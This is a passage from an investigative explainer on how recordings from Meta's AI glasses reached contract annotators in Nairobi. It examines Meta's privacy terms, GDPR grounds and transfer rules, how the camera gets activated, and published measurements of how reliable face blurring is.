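One of those critics is Kleanthi Sardeli of NOYB, a privacy group based in Vienna. *Eyes Wide Open?*, a note for business clients by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that NOYB argues people may not realise the camera is recording, and that companies should need explicit consent to train AI on such data. Petter Flink of IMY, the Swedish privacy authority, also doubted that users know what goes on behind the scenes.

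### What buyers heard in the shop

The reporters asked about privacy at ten Swedish retailers that sell the glasses, and staff reassured them. Ten shops are too few to show what most customers hear, and a shop assistant's answer can't change what Meta's terms allow. But hardly anyone reads the terms before buying, so what staff say may be the only explanation a buyer gets.

A reassurance of this kind can easily be half true. A shop assistant who tells a customer that photos stay on the phone is right about the album but not about visual queries. The customer can leave with the wrong idea even if the assistant was neither lying nor careless.

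Two optician chains, Synsam and Synoptik, also replied to the newspapers. Neither runs Meta's review system, so they can answer for how they train their staff but not for what happens to a picture after it is taken. Synoptik is less independent of Meta than Synsam is, because it belongs to Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica.

The guide for sales staff at Sunglass Hut, another EssilorLuxottica chain, suggests what guidance a shop assistant might have. If a customer asks how the glasses obtain consent, the scripted answer is that users are responsible for getting it before they film people. Asking first is sensible, but a wearer who doesn't know that contractors may look at the pictures can't ask a friend to agree to that.

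Meta also marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", a slogan that Politis' *Meta Faces Privacy Lawsuit Over AI Smart Glasses* quotes from the American lawsuit. A buyer who had seen the slogan had less reason to look for exceptions.

### What the terms tell a careful reader

Engadget's *Meta's AI display glasses reportedly share intimate videos with human moderators* points out that to use the assistant, wearers must accept terms that allow people to review what it captures. The line on "automated or manual (human)" review covers users' interactions with Meta's AI, including the content of their conversations and messages. The terms also warn users not to share information they don't want the AI to use and keep.

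Those lines are fairly clear to someone typing to a chatbot, who can see exactly what they are about to send. A wearer has to work out that a picture of the kitchen is also part of a "conversation", and that the warning covers whatever is on the counter.

The glasses have their own privacy policy, which is less clear about pictures than the AI terms are. In the American version, Meta (2025) says that photos, videos and voice recordings used with the assistant "may be used to improve Meta products". The section on voice adds that "trained reviewers" process transcripts and recordings, and that vendors receive them. The section on glasses does not mention reviewers looking at pictures, only that Meta may share a photo taken to answer a question with third parties, "as described in Meta's AI Terms".

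A careful reader of this policy would learn that a person might hear their voice, but would have to open a second document to learn that someone might also see their bathroom. The policy also covers Meta's virtual reality headsets, so readers have to get past eye tracking, avatars and hand movements before they reach the glasses. The section on glasses doesn't name any country where the vendors work.

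Meta has revised the policy since the investigation, but the Canadian version that took effect in June 2026 still mentions the reviewers under voice and not under pictures. Meta did change the part on live translation and captions. In the 2025 American text, the glasses and the phone app process the sound, and the Canadian version adds Meta's servers. Meta deletes the audio once the wearer has finished, but the audio of a translated conversation includes the speech of someone who isn't wearing the glasses.

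Finding the right document also takes some effort. Meta split its AI terms in 2026 into versions for Britain, Brazil, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world, according to Somantix Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, part of a newsletter that tracks companies' terms. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* noted that in an earlier revision Meta had removed the passage pointing readers of the global terms to the regional ones. The glasses policy also varies by country, and Meta (2026) gave Britain a new version on 12 October.

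IMY, the authority that enforces privacy law in Sweden, supports the critics on this point in general terms. In *Smart glasses*, guidance last updated in August 2026, it warns that buyers may find it hard to understand what they are agreeing to let a manufacturer do with their recordings, and that manufacturers often want to train AI on them. The guidance isn't a ruling on Meta's terms, and its practical advice is for wearers to be careful what they film. Still, it is hard to blame customers for misunderstanding terms that the regulator itself considers difficult.

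### The choices a wearer has

During setup, wearers can decline to share "Additional Data" about how they use the glasses, but they must share "Essential Data", which includes battery condition, Wi-Fi status, crashes and how often the glasses are used. Meta uses the additional data to develop and personalise its products.

Neither category includes photos or videos, so a cautious buyer who declines to share Additional Data has refused something fairly harmless and hasn't changed how their photos and videos are handled. The buyer might naturally remember this later as having said no to sharing.

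Cloud storage is also optional, and the setting is just as easy to misread. Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* recommends switching it off because this "keeps everything on your device". That is true of the album, but a picture still goes to Meta when the wearer asks the assistant about it.

The assistant can't answer without the picture, but Meta doesn't have to keep the picture afterwards, train on it or show it to a contractor. In March, wearers couldn't allow the assistant to use the picture without also allowing the rest. The critics were right about this when the investigation came out, though the September setting for visual data has since removed much of the objection for wearers who find the setting.

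For voice recordings, by contrast, Meta told owners by email in April 2025 that the option to refuse storage was "no longer available", MacRumors (2025) reported. Owners in the United States could then only delete recordings after they were stored or give up voice control, according to The Decoder.

Meta's promise not to train on ordinary photos also covers those taken with the command "Hey Meta, take a photo", according to Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier*. If a wearer gives that command in front of an open wardrobe, the picture goes to the album, but if they ask which shirt goes with the trousers, Meta could keep the picture and show it to a contractor. Both requests start with "Hey Meta", and the wearer may well not know that Meta treats them differently.

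Meta could have let American owners keep a choice about whether it stores their voice recordings. Under its notice for India, which took effect on the same day in July 2025 as the American one, owners have that choice, and voice controls work either way. The products differ somewhat, since the Indian notice covers voice commands rather than the full assistant. But that difference doesn't seem to explain why Americans have no choice even over simple commands, such as asking for the next song.

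### Whether Meta needs agreement at all

The lack of agreement that critics point to would not by itself make the review illegal under European law. Consent is only one of six legal grounds the GDPR gives companies for using personal data. A company can also use data it needs to provide a service the customer asked for, such as answering the question about the plant. Or it can claim a legitimate interest, meaning a good reason that people's own interests don't outweigh.

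Meta has relied on legitimate interest to train AI on Europeans' data. It notified EU users in the app and by email in the spring of 2025, with a link to an objection form, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). Companies that rely on legitimate interest usually offer such a form because they use people's data unless those people object. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts on this basis.

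However, a public post is very different from a clip of someone undressing. The person who wrote the post meant others to read it, which matters a great deal when a court weighs the company's interest against the writer's. Sardeli's demand for explicit consent goes further than the Cologne ruling would require for posts, but it looks much more reasonable for footage filmed in bedrooms.

The law is probably already on her side when the footage shows sex. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, and a company would normally need explicit consent to use them, not just a legitimate interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about Meta, that the prohibition applies whether or not a company set out to obtain sensitive data, so it would not be enough for Meta to say that it never wanted such clips. Meta's better defence would be that nobody in the clip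 was identifiable, which depends on how well the blurring worked.

Whichever legal ground Meta uses, the GDPR requires it to tell people why it uses their data, who or what kind of organisation receives the data, and whether the data are sent outside the EU. The law firm Stephenson Harwood predicts that burying human review in long terms is "unlikely to satisfy regulators' expectations". Law firms sell advice on avoiding this sort of trouble, but the prediction fits the text of the GDPR, which requires this information to be concise and easy to find. The charge that Meta explained too little is therefore easier to prove than the charge that it lacked consent, because Meta had to explain what it did even if it never needed anyone's consent.

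All of this assumes that the GDPR covers the clips, and the annotators' accounts don't show that any of the clips came from Europe. UploadVR described Live AI as available in the United States and Canada, so the longer videos are less likely to have come from a European wearer's assistant. European wearers could still have sent single pictures.

### The people in front of the camera

Better terms would not help the people filmed. A guest at dinner doesn't receive Meta's emails about AI training, and can hardly use a form to object to a picture they don't know exists. The lawyers in the American case now write about these people too, calling them "bystanders".

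Meta answers this objection by pointing to the light that shows when the glasses are recording. Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, has said that nobody has demonstrated thorough field tests showing that the light works as a warning, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta addresses privacy concerns regarding AI Glasses*. Meta says the white light gave the best combination of visibility and experience. Some wearers have covered the light with tape or removed it, although according to Sunglass Hut's staff guide, the camera won't record when the light is blocked.

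Even if everyone noticed the light, they would learn only that the camera was on. A dinner guest couldn't tell from it whether a picture was for the wearer's album or would be sent to Meta, and might object to one but not the other.

The law also treats the wearer and Meta differently. Someone who films for private purposes is generally outside the GDPR, but IMY explains that the regulation applies once the wearer shares a video with a wide audience or uses the glasses in a business. Swedish criminal law still forbids secretly filming a person indoors at home, in a toilet or in a changing room. The man with the bedside table could have committed a crime if he had done this on purpose in Sweden, but he probably did nothing illegal if he forgot the glasses.

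Meta can't use the exemption for private life, because it stores the clip and passes it to a contractor as a company. It needs a legal ground for using the woman's image as well as her husband's, and he can't consent for her. A legitimate interest might cover a passer-by in the corner of a street scene, but it would be a poor argument for keeping a video of her changing clothes. This is the strongest part of the critics' case, and it would remain strong even if every wearer had read the terms.

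### Sending footage to Kenya

For wearers in the EU, an Irish subsidiary of Meta is responsible for the data. Meta's Irish terms name Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the other party to the contract (Meta, 2025). The GDPR lets such a company use subcontractors without asking each customer, which some critics of the work in Kenya overlook. But the company must choose subcontractors that can protect the data, bind them by contract and give them instructions, and it remains responsible for what they do. The newspapers asked Petra Wierup, also of IMY, about subcontractors outside the EU. The principle in those cases is that protection must not weaken when the data leave the EU.

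An unnamed European executive at Meta told the newspapers that the same rules apply wherever the data is processed. The executive is right about responsibility. Meta can't escape European law by having the work done in Nairobi, and a Swedish wearer has the same rights whether the annotator is there or in Dublin. If anything, the reply means that what the annotators describe should be held to a higher standard.

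The executive's reply is wrong about transfers, because the GDPR has a chapter of rules that apply only when data leave the EU. These rules are lighter if the EU has issued an adequacy decision, a ruling that the receiving country protects personal data well enough without extra safeguards. Kenya had none when the annotators did this work, so companies had to rely on contractual protections, as CW Pakistan explained. Companies must also check whether local law would prevent the subcontractor from keeping its promises. Meta may have done all this properly, but the executive's reply doesn't show whether it did.

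The reply also doesn't address what bothers people. A wearer may care that someone in Nairobi can see their living room, whatever the contract says, and a Swedish inspector can't easily visit the office to check. European regulators recommend that companies name the countries they send data to, so that people can decide whether it matters to them.

The legal position may soon change. The EU and Kenya began adequacy talks in 2024, and on 16 November 2026 their data protection chiefs announced progress towards the first such arrangement with an African country (McGrath and Kassait, *Joint press statement*, 2026). The technical negotiations are over, and both sides now have to begin formal adoption. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that once they finish, data could move between them without additional safeguards.

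Outsourcing is one of the main reasons for the deal. *Kenya Nears EU Data Agreement for Outsourcing Ambitions* (Musoba, 2026) reports that the joint statement refers to investment in business process outsourcing. Easier data transfers could help Kenyan companies win European clients. Neither side has said when the deal will take effect, and the European Commission must still consult the European data protection authorities and get the member states' approval.

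An adequacy decision would make future contracts of this kind simpler for Meta or any other company that sends Europeans' pictures to Nairobi. It wouldn't legalise earlier transfers, and Meta would still have to tell a wearer in Gothenburg that someone may look at their pictures.

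## How the recordings began and how they reached Nairobi

The glasses don't send Meta everything they film, so whether contractors in Nairobi could see a clip depends on how the camera started. A wearer can take a photo or video, ask the assistant about something in view, or start a Live AI session. The assistant can also start because it wrongly detected its wake phrase, which is called a false activation. The annotators usually didn't see what had started the camera, so matching their clips to these causes relies partly on inference.

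### Photos and videos for the album

On Ray-Ban Meta glasses, pressing the button on the frame takes a photo, and holding it down starts a video that runs until the wearer presses it again, according to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*. Saying "Hey Meta, take a video" also starts a video. The glasses store the file in their own memory until the Meta AI app moves it to the phone's photo app, which happens automatically on most phones.

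Wearers can press the button by accident. On the older Ray-Ban Stories, a tap started a video, and the button was exactly where a reviewer put a finger to take the glasses off, according to Popular Science's *Ray-Ban Stories Smart Sunglasses Review*. On the newer glasses, a tap only takes a photo, so an accidental press is less likely to start a video.

Either way, the file has so far gone no further than the phone. It can go on to Meta's servers if the owner has turned on cloud storage. Some features need cloud storage, such as sending a friend a photo by voice, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Meta also says that wearers who take a photo with the button can ask about it if they say "Hey Meta" within a few seconds. The album photo then becomes a visual query and goes to the assistant as well.

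Meta says it doesn't train AI on cloud copies of the album. If that is true, an ordinary video could have reached an annotator only if the wearer shared it with Meta AI or posted it somewhere. Nothing the annotators described clearly indicates that Meta trained AI on the cloud copies.

### Pictures for the assistant

When a wearer makes a visual query, the picture goes to Meta immediately. Meta keeps the question, picture and reply in the app under "Chats", so a wearer who checks there can see what the camera captured.

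A single request for help choosing an outfit would make the glasses capture and upload dozens of images of the wearer's home, according to MacRumors' *Meta is Probably Training AI on Images Taken by Meta Ray-Bans* (2024). Someone making that request is quite likely to be half dressed.

Meta was once fairly open about how it handled users' photos. In its early FAQ for the feature, quoted in Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues*, Meta said that "all photos processed with AI are stored" and that "trained reviewers" would help to train its AI on them. According to UploadVR, contractors in countries with cheap labour, such as Kenya, also rate a portion of the assistant's replies.

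Meta itself has documented the route from the glasses to its servers and then to a human reviewer. Placing the reviewer of any particular picture in Nairobi requires an inference, but a modest one, because annotators there described checking this kind of exchange.

### When the assistant starts by mistake

Visual queries began in early 2024, when the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me", followed by the question. Late that year, Meta let the assistant decide whether a question needed a picture, so "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" was enough. UploadVR argues that this made the assistant more natural to use but also far more likely to take unwanted pictures.

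Suppose a man's glasses mistake something on the radio for "Hey Meta" while he is in the bathroom. He then holds up an empty bottle and asks his partner, "What is this doing here?" Under the old rule, the assistant would have sent Meta a picture only if it had also misheard an instruction to look. Under the new rule, it sends a picture of the bathroom because it correctly decides that his question is about something in front of him.

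UploadVR gives no figures for how often this happens, but its reasoning is sound. Wearers may also underestimate how much the assistant records. Engadget tells owners that they will probably be surprised by the number of recordings in the app's voice log, even if they rarely talk to Meta AI. The log also includes deliberate requests, so not every recording in it was made by mistake.

The glasses can also respond to a follow-up without hearing "Hey Meta" again. Meta says they don't react to speech that isn't meant for them, but that depends on software correctly identifying such speech, for example when a wearer asks about the weather and then turns to talk to somebody in the room.

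Meta tells customers that recording "only happens when the wearer deliberately activates it", by voice or button. But Meta also has a procedure for "false wakes" and says it stores voice recordings even when a wearer sets off the assistant unintentionally, so its statement to customers can't be quite right. The procedure covers sound, and Meta doesn't explain in its voice notice what happens to a picture the glasses took at the same moment.

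The assistant normally answers aloud, so after a false activation the wearer may hear it describe the bathroom and realise what has happened, but Meta already has the picture by then.

### Live AI and other continuous capture

Live AI arrived in December 2024, as MacRumors' *Meta's Smart Glasses Gain Live AI and Live Translation* (2024) reported. A wearer starts it by saying "Hey Meta, start live AI" and can then talk without the wake phrase. The session runs until the wearer pauses or stops it, by voice or on the touchpad, according to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*. One tap on the touchpad pauses the session and another resumes it, so a wearer who has paused it could conceivably restart the camera just by handling the frame.

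Engadget reports that Meta stores the camera footage from Live AI and that contractors review and label it. Wearers can read and delete their session transcripts in the app. Meta's instructions don't include a way to watch the footage, so a wearer may be less likely to discover an embarrassing moment than with a visual query, where the picture appears beside the question.

Meta compares Live AI to a "continuous series of low-resolution images" in *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*. An annotator viewing what Live AI sends might therefore see something closer to a jerky slideshow than a film. The images would still show who came into a room and what they did there, but the number on a bank card would be hard to read.

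Autocapture, the feature that page describes, also lets the camera run without a command for each shot. The wearer starts a session, and the glasses record short clips when the assistant detects moments worth keeping, such as a birthday cake. The AI version is limited to people in the United States and Canada who have signed up to try new features. It needs cloud storage, so images leave the glasses, but Meta doesn't mention contractors reviewing them, and nothing in the annotators' accounts points specifically to autocapture.

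Live AI was also available only in the United States and Canada at the time of the investigation, so it would not explain a long video from a European wearer.

### The reporters' test in Sweden

The Swedish reporters used the glasses they bought in Gothenburg to test the first part of the data's route. They declined to share extra data and found that the assistant didn't interpret images without an internet connection. They also saw the app contact Meta servers in Denmark and in Luleå, in northern Sweden.

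The test with images confirms Meta's description of a visual query. This matters mainly because a customer might have heard in a shop that everything stayed on the phone. Refusing to share extra data made no difference, probably because, as Meta states, that choice doesn't cover photos and videos.

The contact with the servers is weaker evidence that pictures were sent. Meta discloses that the glasses generate data on their performance and use "continuously and in real-time", and that it can store this data on its own servers. The formats it lists for the data include numbers, text and audio, but not images. A connection to Luleå could have carried either a picture of the reporter's desk or a battery reading. Apps usually encrypt their traffic, so an observer can see which server a phone contacts more easily than what it sends.

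Once a picture is on Meta's servers, the company can copy it to another data centre, add it to a queue and show it to an annotator, and a phone in Sweden would not show any of this. The file may never be stored in Kenya, since an annotator in Nairobi can view it on a screen while it stays on a server in Europe or the United States.

The evidence for that last stretch is the annotators' testimony, Sama's contract, and Meta's confirmation that contractors review what people share with its assistant. These are consistent with each other, and there is little reason to doubt that customers' pictures reached Nairobi. But the test didn't follow a picture there, so accounts that present it as proof of the whole journey are wrong.

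### The glasses on the bedside table

The worker described the bedside clip as showing a man putting down his glasses and leaving, and his wife then coming in to change her clothes. A single photo can't show that sequence, so the camera must have kept running unless the worker pieced the story together from several pictures. An accidental visual query, UploadVR's main explanation for the intimate material, could account for a picture from a bathroom but fits this clip badly.

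The scene is consistent with an ordinary video. The glasses stop recording after 30 seconds by default, according to Meta's *Guide to shooting POV with AI glasses*, and the owner can raise the limit to three minutes on most models. Meta has since promised five minutes on newer Ray-Bans, though one buyer complained that the option was missing (Dabedgonzales, in *Missing 1080p @60fps and 5 minutes video length*). The default 30 seconds would leave little time for the man to start the video, take off the glasses, put them down and leave, and for his wife to come in and start changing, but three minutes would be plenty.

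The glasses can also record time-lapses. On one Oakley model, Meta allows up to 30 minutes of recording, which the glasses compress to a tenth of its length. A time-lapse would have shown the woman changing at ten times normal speed, and the worker would presumably have mentioned that.

It is harder to explain how an ordinary video would have reached Nairobi, because the man would have had to share it with Meta AI. Someone who had secretly filmed his partner would have had little reason to do that. If he had forgotten the camera was recording, he might have shared the video without watching it to the end, but that would require two oversights instead of one.

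Live AI needs only one. The man could have asked the assistant for help with something around the house, got his answer and taken off the glasses, thinking the conversation was over. Meta gives no time limit for a session, so the camera could have kept filming for longer than an ordinary video allows, and the footage would have gone to Meta without him doing anything more. Of the documented routes, this one best explains both the scene and how it reached an annotator.

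This explanation is weakest in assuming that Live AI keeps running after the glasses come off. Meta's instructions list voice commands and the touchpad as ways to stop a session, but don't mention taking off the glasses. Its instructions for photos and videos don't mention it either.

Meta is clearer with outside developers, whose apps can also use the camera. Taking off the glasses can pause or stop such an app's session, but only "when wear detection is enabled", according to Meta's *Integration overview*. Meta's *Session lifecycle* explained in March 2026, shortly after the investigation, that closing the hinges stops the stream and ends the session. The glasses can therefore detect when somebody has taken them off, at least some of the time, though dirt on the sensors can interfere.

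If Live AI follows the same rules, the man must have left the arms of the glasses open, and wear detection must have been off or have failed. Many people put their glasses down without folding them, but wear detection being off or failing would make the clip more unusual. Meta tells wearers to take off the glasses *and* close the hinges to end an autocapture session, which suggests that taking them off may not always be enough.

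Anyone in the United States with a pair of the glasses could check this by starting Live AI, putting the glasses on a table and waiting. The result would be useful but not conclusive, because Meta updates the software often and the clip is from February 2026 or earlier.

If the clip did come from Live AI, the man had turned on the camera himself and then forgotten about it, so the glasses had not started filming on their own. In that case he was also probably in North America, so European privacy law would be unlikely to apply to the recording that people most often cite when calling for Europe to act.

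### What the recording light could have told them

When people worry about unnoticed filming, Meta usually points to the white light on the front of the frame. In *Privacy, built in every pair*, Meta says it designed the light "solely to let others know" that the wearer is capturing something. The light faces away from the wearer, so it is little help to someone who has forgotten that the camera is on.

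A second light of adjustable brightness, near the right of the frame, changes colour to show the wearer what the camera and other functions are doing, according to Meta's *Notification LED on AI glasses*. Meta says the wearer can also hear a shutter sound, though it wouldn't carry far. These signals are useful to someone wearing the glasses, but a man who had left the room without the glasses wouldn't have noticed either one.

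His wife was in a better position to notice. According to Meta's figures in ConnectSafely's *Guide to Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses*, the front light is visible from 24 feet (about seven metres) or more indoors, a distance longer than most bedrooms. But she would have had to see the glasses from the front and know what the light meant. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people don't recognise it. Even someone who does may not expect unworn glasses on a bedside table to be filming.

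It is also a little uncertain when the light comes on. In March Meta said it always does when the camera captures anything, and UploadVR agreed. But in its July answers Meta describes the light only for content captured "for your gallery", which doesn't include pictures taken for the assistant. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) similarly treats help from the assistant separately from traditional photos and videos. For autocapture, Meta mentions the light when the glasses record a clip, but not while the assistant looks through the low-resolution images to choose one.

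This may only be imprecise wording, and it isn't evidence that the light stayed off during Live AI sessions. Meta may also want to leave room for later products. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts a Financial Times report that executives had discussed keeping the light off while Meta's prototype glasses take photos every few seconds, though the plan could still change.

The glasses don't record when something covers the recording light, but until a fix in August 2026 they apparently checked for this only at the start of a recording, according to Android Authority. People filmed secretly by covering the light a moment later. The light could also have been covered by accident during a recording, if the man put his glasses down against a book that hid the light but not the camera.

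### Could the footage have come from volunteers?

Some of the clips may have come from volunteers rather than customers. Meta has trained AI on video from people who agreed to wear cameras, as in the Ego4D project, and it makes research glasses called Aria. Volunteers who wear a camera for hours will sometimes forget about it, and would record long, aimless footage in which, for example, a man takes off his glasses and his wife walks in. An annotator would have trouble telling such a clip from a customer's.

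The annotators described two kinds of work, so their material may have come from more than one source. One was outlining flower pots and traffic signs in videos, which is a normal way to prepare training data from any source, including volunteers. The other was rating whether the assistant had answered a question correctly, which only makes sense for footage from someone who asked it something.

Fortune says the footage came from users who "opt into data sharing for AI training purposes". That is hard to reconcile with Meta's early statement that it stored all photos processed with AI and used them for training, or with the lack of any opt-out when the story broke. Wearers may have opted in only by choosing to use the assistant.

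The best evidence against the idea that the clips came from a research study is that Meta hasn't used it as a defence. When iRobot was questioned about its Roomba pictures, it pointed to test devices and signed agreements, and a similar answer from Meta could have silenced much of the criticism. Meta's statements since March have instead been about what people share with Meta AI. Meta may not have known where every clip came from, especially if it never identified the ones the workers described. But if it could have attributed the clips to a study rather than to its customers, it probably would have done so within the week.

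## How well Meta's filtering hid people's identities

Meta says that it filtered the clips before annotators saw them, and that the filtering can include blurring faces. According to Help Net Security, former Meta employees told the Swedish newspapers that software automatically blurs faces in annotation data. The annotators said that some faces stayed visible, and a former employee said that the algorithm sometimes misses faces, especially in difficult light.

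These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the annotators don't say that Meta skipped the blurring, and Meta hasn't said that the blurring never fails. The important question is how often it fails. Neither side has given a number, but tests of similar software give a rough idea.

### How face blurring works

The software checks footage for faces one frame at a time. A detector picks out regions that might contain a face and gives each one a confidence score. The software treats regions that score above a set threshold as faces and blurs them.

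Covering the face is the easier part of hiding someone's identity, if the blur is heavy enough. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) found in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* that face-recognition software could still match about half of lightly blurred faces to the original pictures.

The threshold is harder to get right. If it is high, the software blurs only what is almost certainly a face and misses some people in profile or in shadow. Lowering it catches more faces but also blurs other things, perhaps including the mug the annotator is supposed to outline.

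Buettner and colleagues measured this trade-off with EgoBlur, a free blurring tool from Meta, on 300 frames of street footage containing 349 faces. At a threshold of 0.9, EgoBlur properly covered 43 per cent of the faces and blurred only three things that weren't faces. At 0.5, it covered 60 per cent but blurred 148 things that weren't faces. The cameras were on a car and a small vehicle in a bicycle lane, so these percentages are a poor guide to footage from glasses, but any detector involves the same trade-off between missing faces and blurring other things.

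For the person filmed, a missed face is much worse than a wrongly blurred object, but blurred objects make the video less useful as training data. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes blurring faces in 10,000 hours of video from cameras on workers' hats. The researchers' detector found 88 per cent of faces if they accepted one false alarm in every five frames, and 77 per cent if they accepted one in every twenty. They released the video at the second setting because false alarms often blur the hands and tools the footage is meant to show. Meta has a similar reason to tolerate some missed faces, though it hasn't said where it sets its threshold.

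### Why a good detector still leaves faces visible

Suppose a detector catches a face in 99 per cent of frames, and a clip shows that face for 300 frames, or ten seconds at 30 frames per second. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the software blurs the face in every frame is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so about 95 per cent of such clips would show the face unblurred in at least one frame. With a detector that caught the face in 99.9 per cent of frames, about a quarter of the clips still would.

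Someone watching at normal speed might miss a face that is unblurred for a thirtieth of a second, but an annotator outlining objects frame by frame could have that face on screen for a minute.

Real misses aren't independent, however. If the detector misses a face because the bedroom is dark, it will probably miss it in the next frame too. In the example, a hundred clips would contain about 300 missed frames. If they all fell in one clip, 99 people would be blurred throughout and one would be recognisable for the full ten seconds. When misses cluster, fewer clips show a face, but those that do show it for much longer.

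*The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) gives some evidence of how well automatic face detection works on first-person video. It reports that RetinaFace, a common detector, found over 99 per cent of faces in a sample of typical frames from its collection of more than 200 hours of video, but only a little over 87 per cent in the most difficult sessions.

Clustering also limits the usual remedy of tracking a face from frame to frame. Hughes and colleagues extend each blur forwards and backwards in time to cover faces that the detector briefly misses. *EgoEMS* (2025), which presents a collection of first-person video from emergency medical care, adds tracking after EgoBlur because EgoBlur may miss faces that are in profile or partly hidden. Tracking would remove most of the isolated clear frames in the example, but it can't follow a face that the detector never finds.

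Using neighbouring frames can't help much with a visual query either, since the query has only one picture. On the other hand, the detector could miss each face only once. If it detected 99 per cent of faces, it would leave one in a hundred visible.

### What researchers have measured

Meta published its own results for EgoBlur in 2023 (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, *EgoBlur*). In 18,508 frames from Meta's Aria research glasses, it found 93.8 per cent of faces in colour video and 89.9 per cent in black and white. It had found 99.8 per cent in ordinary videos of people's faces, so faces were clearly harder to detect in footage from a moving head.

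The results for difficult frames are more relevant to the annotators' accounts. When the lighting was too dark, EgoBlur found 85 per cent of faces in colour video and 76 per cent in black and white. When the edge of the picture cut off part of a face, it found about half or fewer, though a partial face is also harder to recognise. Meta's own measurements support what the former employee said about difficult light. If an annotator saw 200 faces in a shift, a detector with EgoBlur's overall rate for colour video would leave about twelve of them uncovered.

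EgoBlur did better in a newer test. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 97.4 per cent of faces in 16,507 frames from smart glasses. But in clips with one intended subject, the test didn't count people in the background, who are often small and harder to detect. The researchers' own system, which looks for whole bodies, found 97.6 per cent of people overall but only 88 per cent when the wearer's head moved quickly.

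The newest detectors also miss small faces. At the setting Hughes and colleagues chose for release, their detector found only half of the smallest faces they tested, which were 24 to 32 pixels across. This could matter for Live AI, which Meta compares to a series of low-resolution images.

Results from one camera don't carry over well to another. RetinaFace found 90.5 per cent of faces in Meta's colour test, but at most 30 per cent in the footage from the workers' hats, which was filmed from above with fisheye lenses that distorted faces. Ray-Ban Meta glasses film from eye level, so faces should be easier to detect in their footage than in the hat footage. The tests also use somewhat different rules for what counts as finding a face. Most tests check whether the detector's box overlaps enough with one drawn by a person, which is not quite the same as checking whether anyone could recognise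 the face afterwards.

It isn't publicly known which filter was used on the footage reviewed in Nairobi. Meta developed EgoBlur for Aria recordings and has since trained a newer version on data that includes 160,000 images from the second-generation Aria glasses. Meta may use a better filter for customers' pictures, or a faster, less accurate one to handle the volume. The published results make the annotators' account very plausible, since even good software would have missed some faces, but they can't show how many.

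### What perfect blurring would leave

Even if the software blurred every face, annotators would still see naked bodies, rooms and bank cards. Meta trained *EgoBlur* to locate only faces and number plates, according to its project page, so there is no reason to expect it to hide the name on a card. Voices can also identify people. Meta says it changes their pitch, but that doesn't remove any names and addresses people say aloud.

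People can also be identified by their bodies. Umair and colleagues trained software to recognise 50 people from how their joints moved as they walked, without using faces or clothing, and it picked the right person 90 per cent of the time. That result depends on having other recordings of the same people, and a clip of a woman changing beside a bed may show hardly any walking. A neighbour who saw the clip might still recognise her from a tattoo or the wallpaper.

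Software can sometimes infer the wearer's gender or race from footage, even though the wearer is usually out of the picture. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI models. Without special training, the best ones guessed gender correctly in 73 per cent of videos, race in 65 per cent and age group in 80 per cent. Always choosing the most common group would have been right 61, 54 and 79 per cent of the time, so the models were barely better than this at guessing age.

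The results for matching videos are more worrying. After training on labelled examples, the best model matched a first-person clip to another by the same wearer 81 per cent of the time, and to a third-person video of the wearer 50 per cent of the time. Another model found the right location 89 per cent of the time. On a separate set of videos that people had filmed in their homes, the two rates for matching wearers fell to 72 and 45 per cent. Without the training, the models were right about a wearer's identity less than 8 per cent of the time.

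Li and colleagues found that the models focused heavily on the wearer's hands, which a face filter doesn't hide. In the home videos, the rooms may also have helped identify the wearer, since two clips from the same kitchen probably come from the same person.

An annotator in Nairobi has no collection of videos to search for a match, so this kind of identification would mainly be a danger if clips leaked. Meta has little need for it because it already keeps wearers' pictures in their accounts. Good face blurring probably makes it hard for annotators to identify strangers. But a woman may mind that an annotator watched her undress, whether or not he could have recognised her.

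### Could Meta have kept such clips out?

Meta could also withhold sensitive clips altogether. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a survey of research on wearable cameras, describes a 2019 system that switches off the video when it detects something sensitive. According to Sunglass Hut's guide for sales staff, Meta already uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, including those against nudity.

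The threshold is easier to choose here than with faces, because Meta loses only one harmless clip with each false alarm. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 clips show someone naked, and that a filter removes 95 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others. Meta would lose about 2,000 harmless clips, and annotators would see five clips of naked people instead of 100.

Some of the clips that the annotators described would be easier for a nudity filter to catch than others. The filter would have little to detect in a clip of a toilet visit that shows only a wall and the wearer's knees. Meta could discard everything filmed in a bathroom, but it would lose the questions about shampoo and medicine bottles that it wants the assistant to answer well.

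Documents are even harder to filter, because reading them aloud is one of the most useful things the assistant does. Software could find and cover long numbers and leave the rest of the page visible, but someone would still have to decide what else counts as private.

Meta could also cover whole bodies. Umair and colleagues' system puts a grey rectangle over each person it detects. The rectangles covered 98 per cent of the visible parts of people, or 88 per cent when the wearer's head moved quickly. This would hide most nudity without the software having to recognise it. The system took about 21 seconds to process a ten-second clip on a small, cheap computer, which is too slow for live video on glasses. The delay would matter much less on Meta's servers, which could finish processing a clip before an annotator sees it. Annotators could still outline the kettle, but they could no longer judge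 the assistant's advice about a shirt.

In its statements about the glasses, Meta says it blurs faces and number plates but doesn't mention a filter for nudity, documents or bank cards. The annotators can't tell whether Meta had no filter for nudity or had one that stopped most of those clips and missed the ones they remember.

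## The annotators' working conditions and the end of Sama's contract

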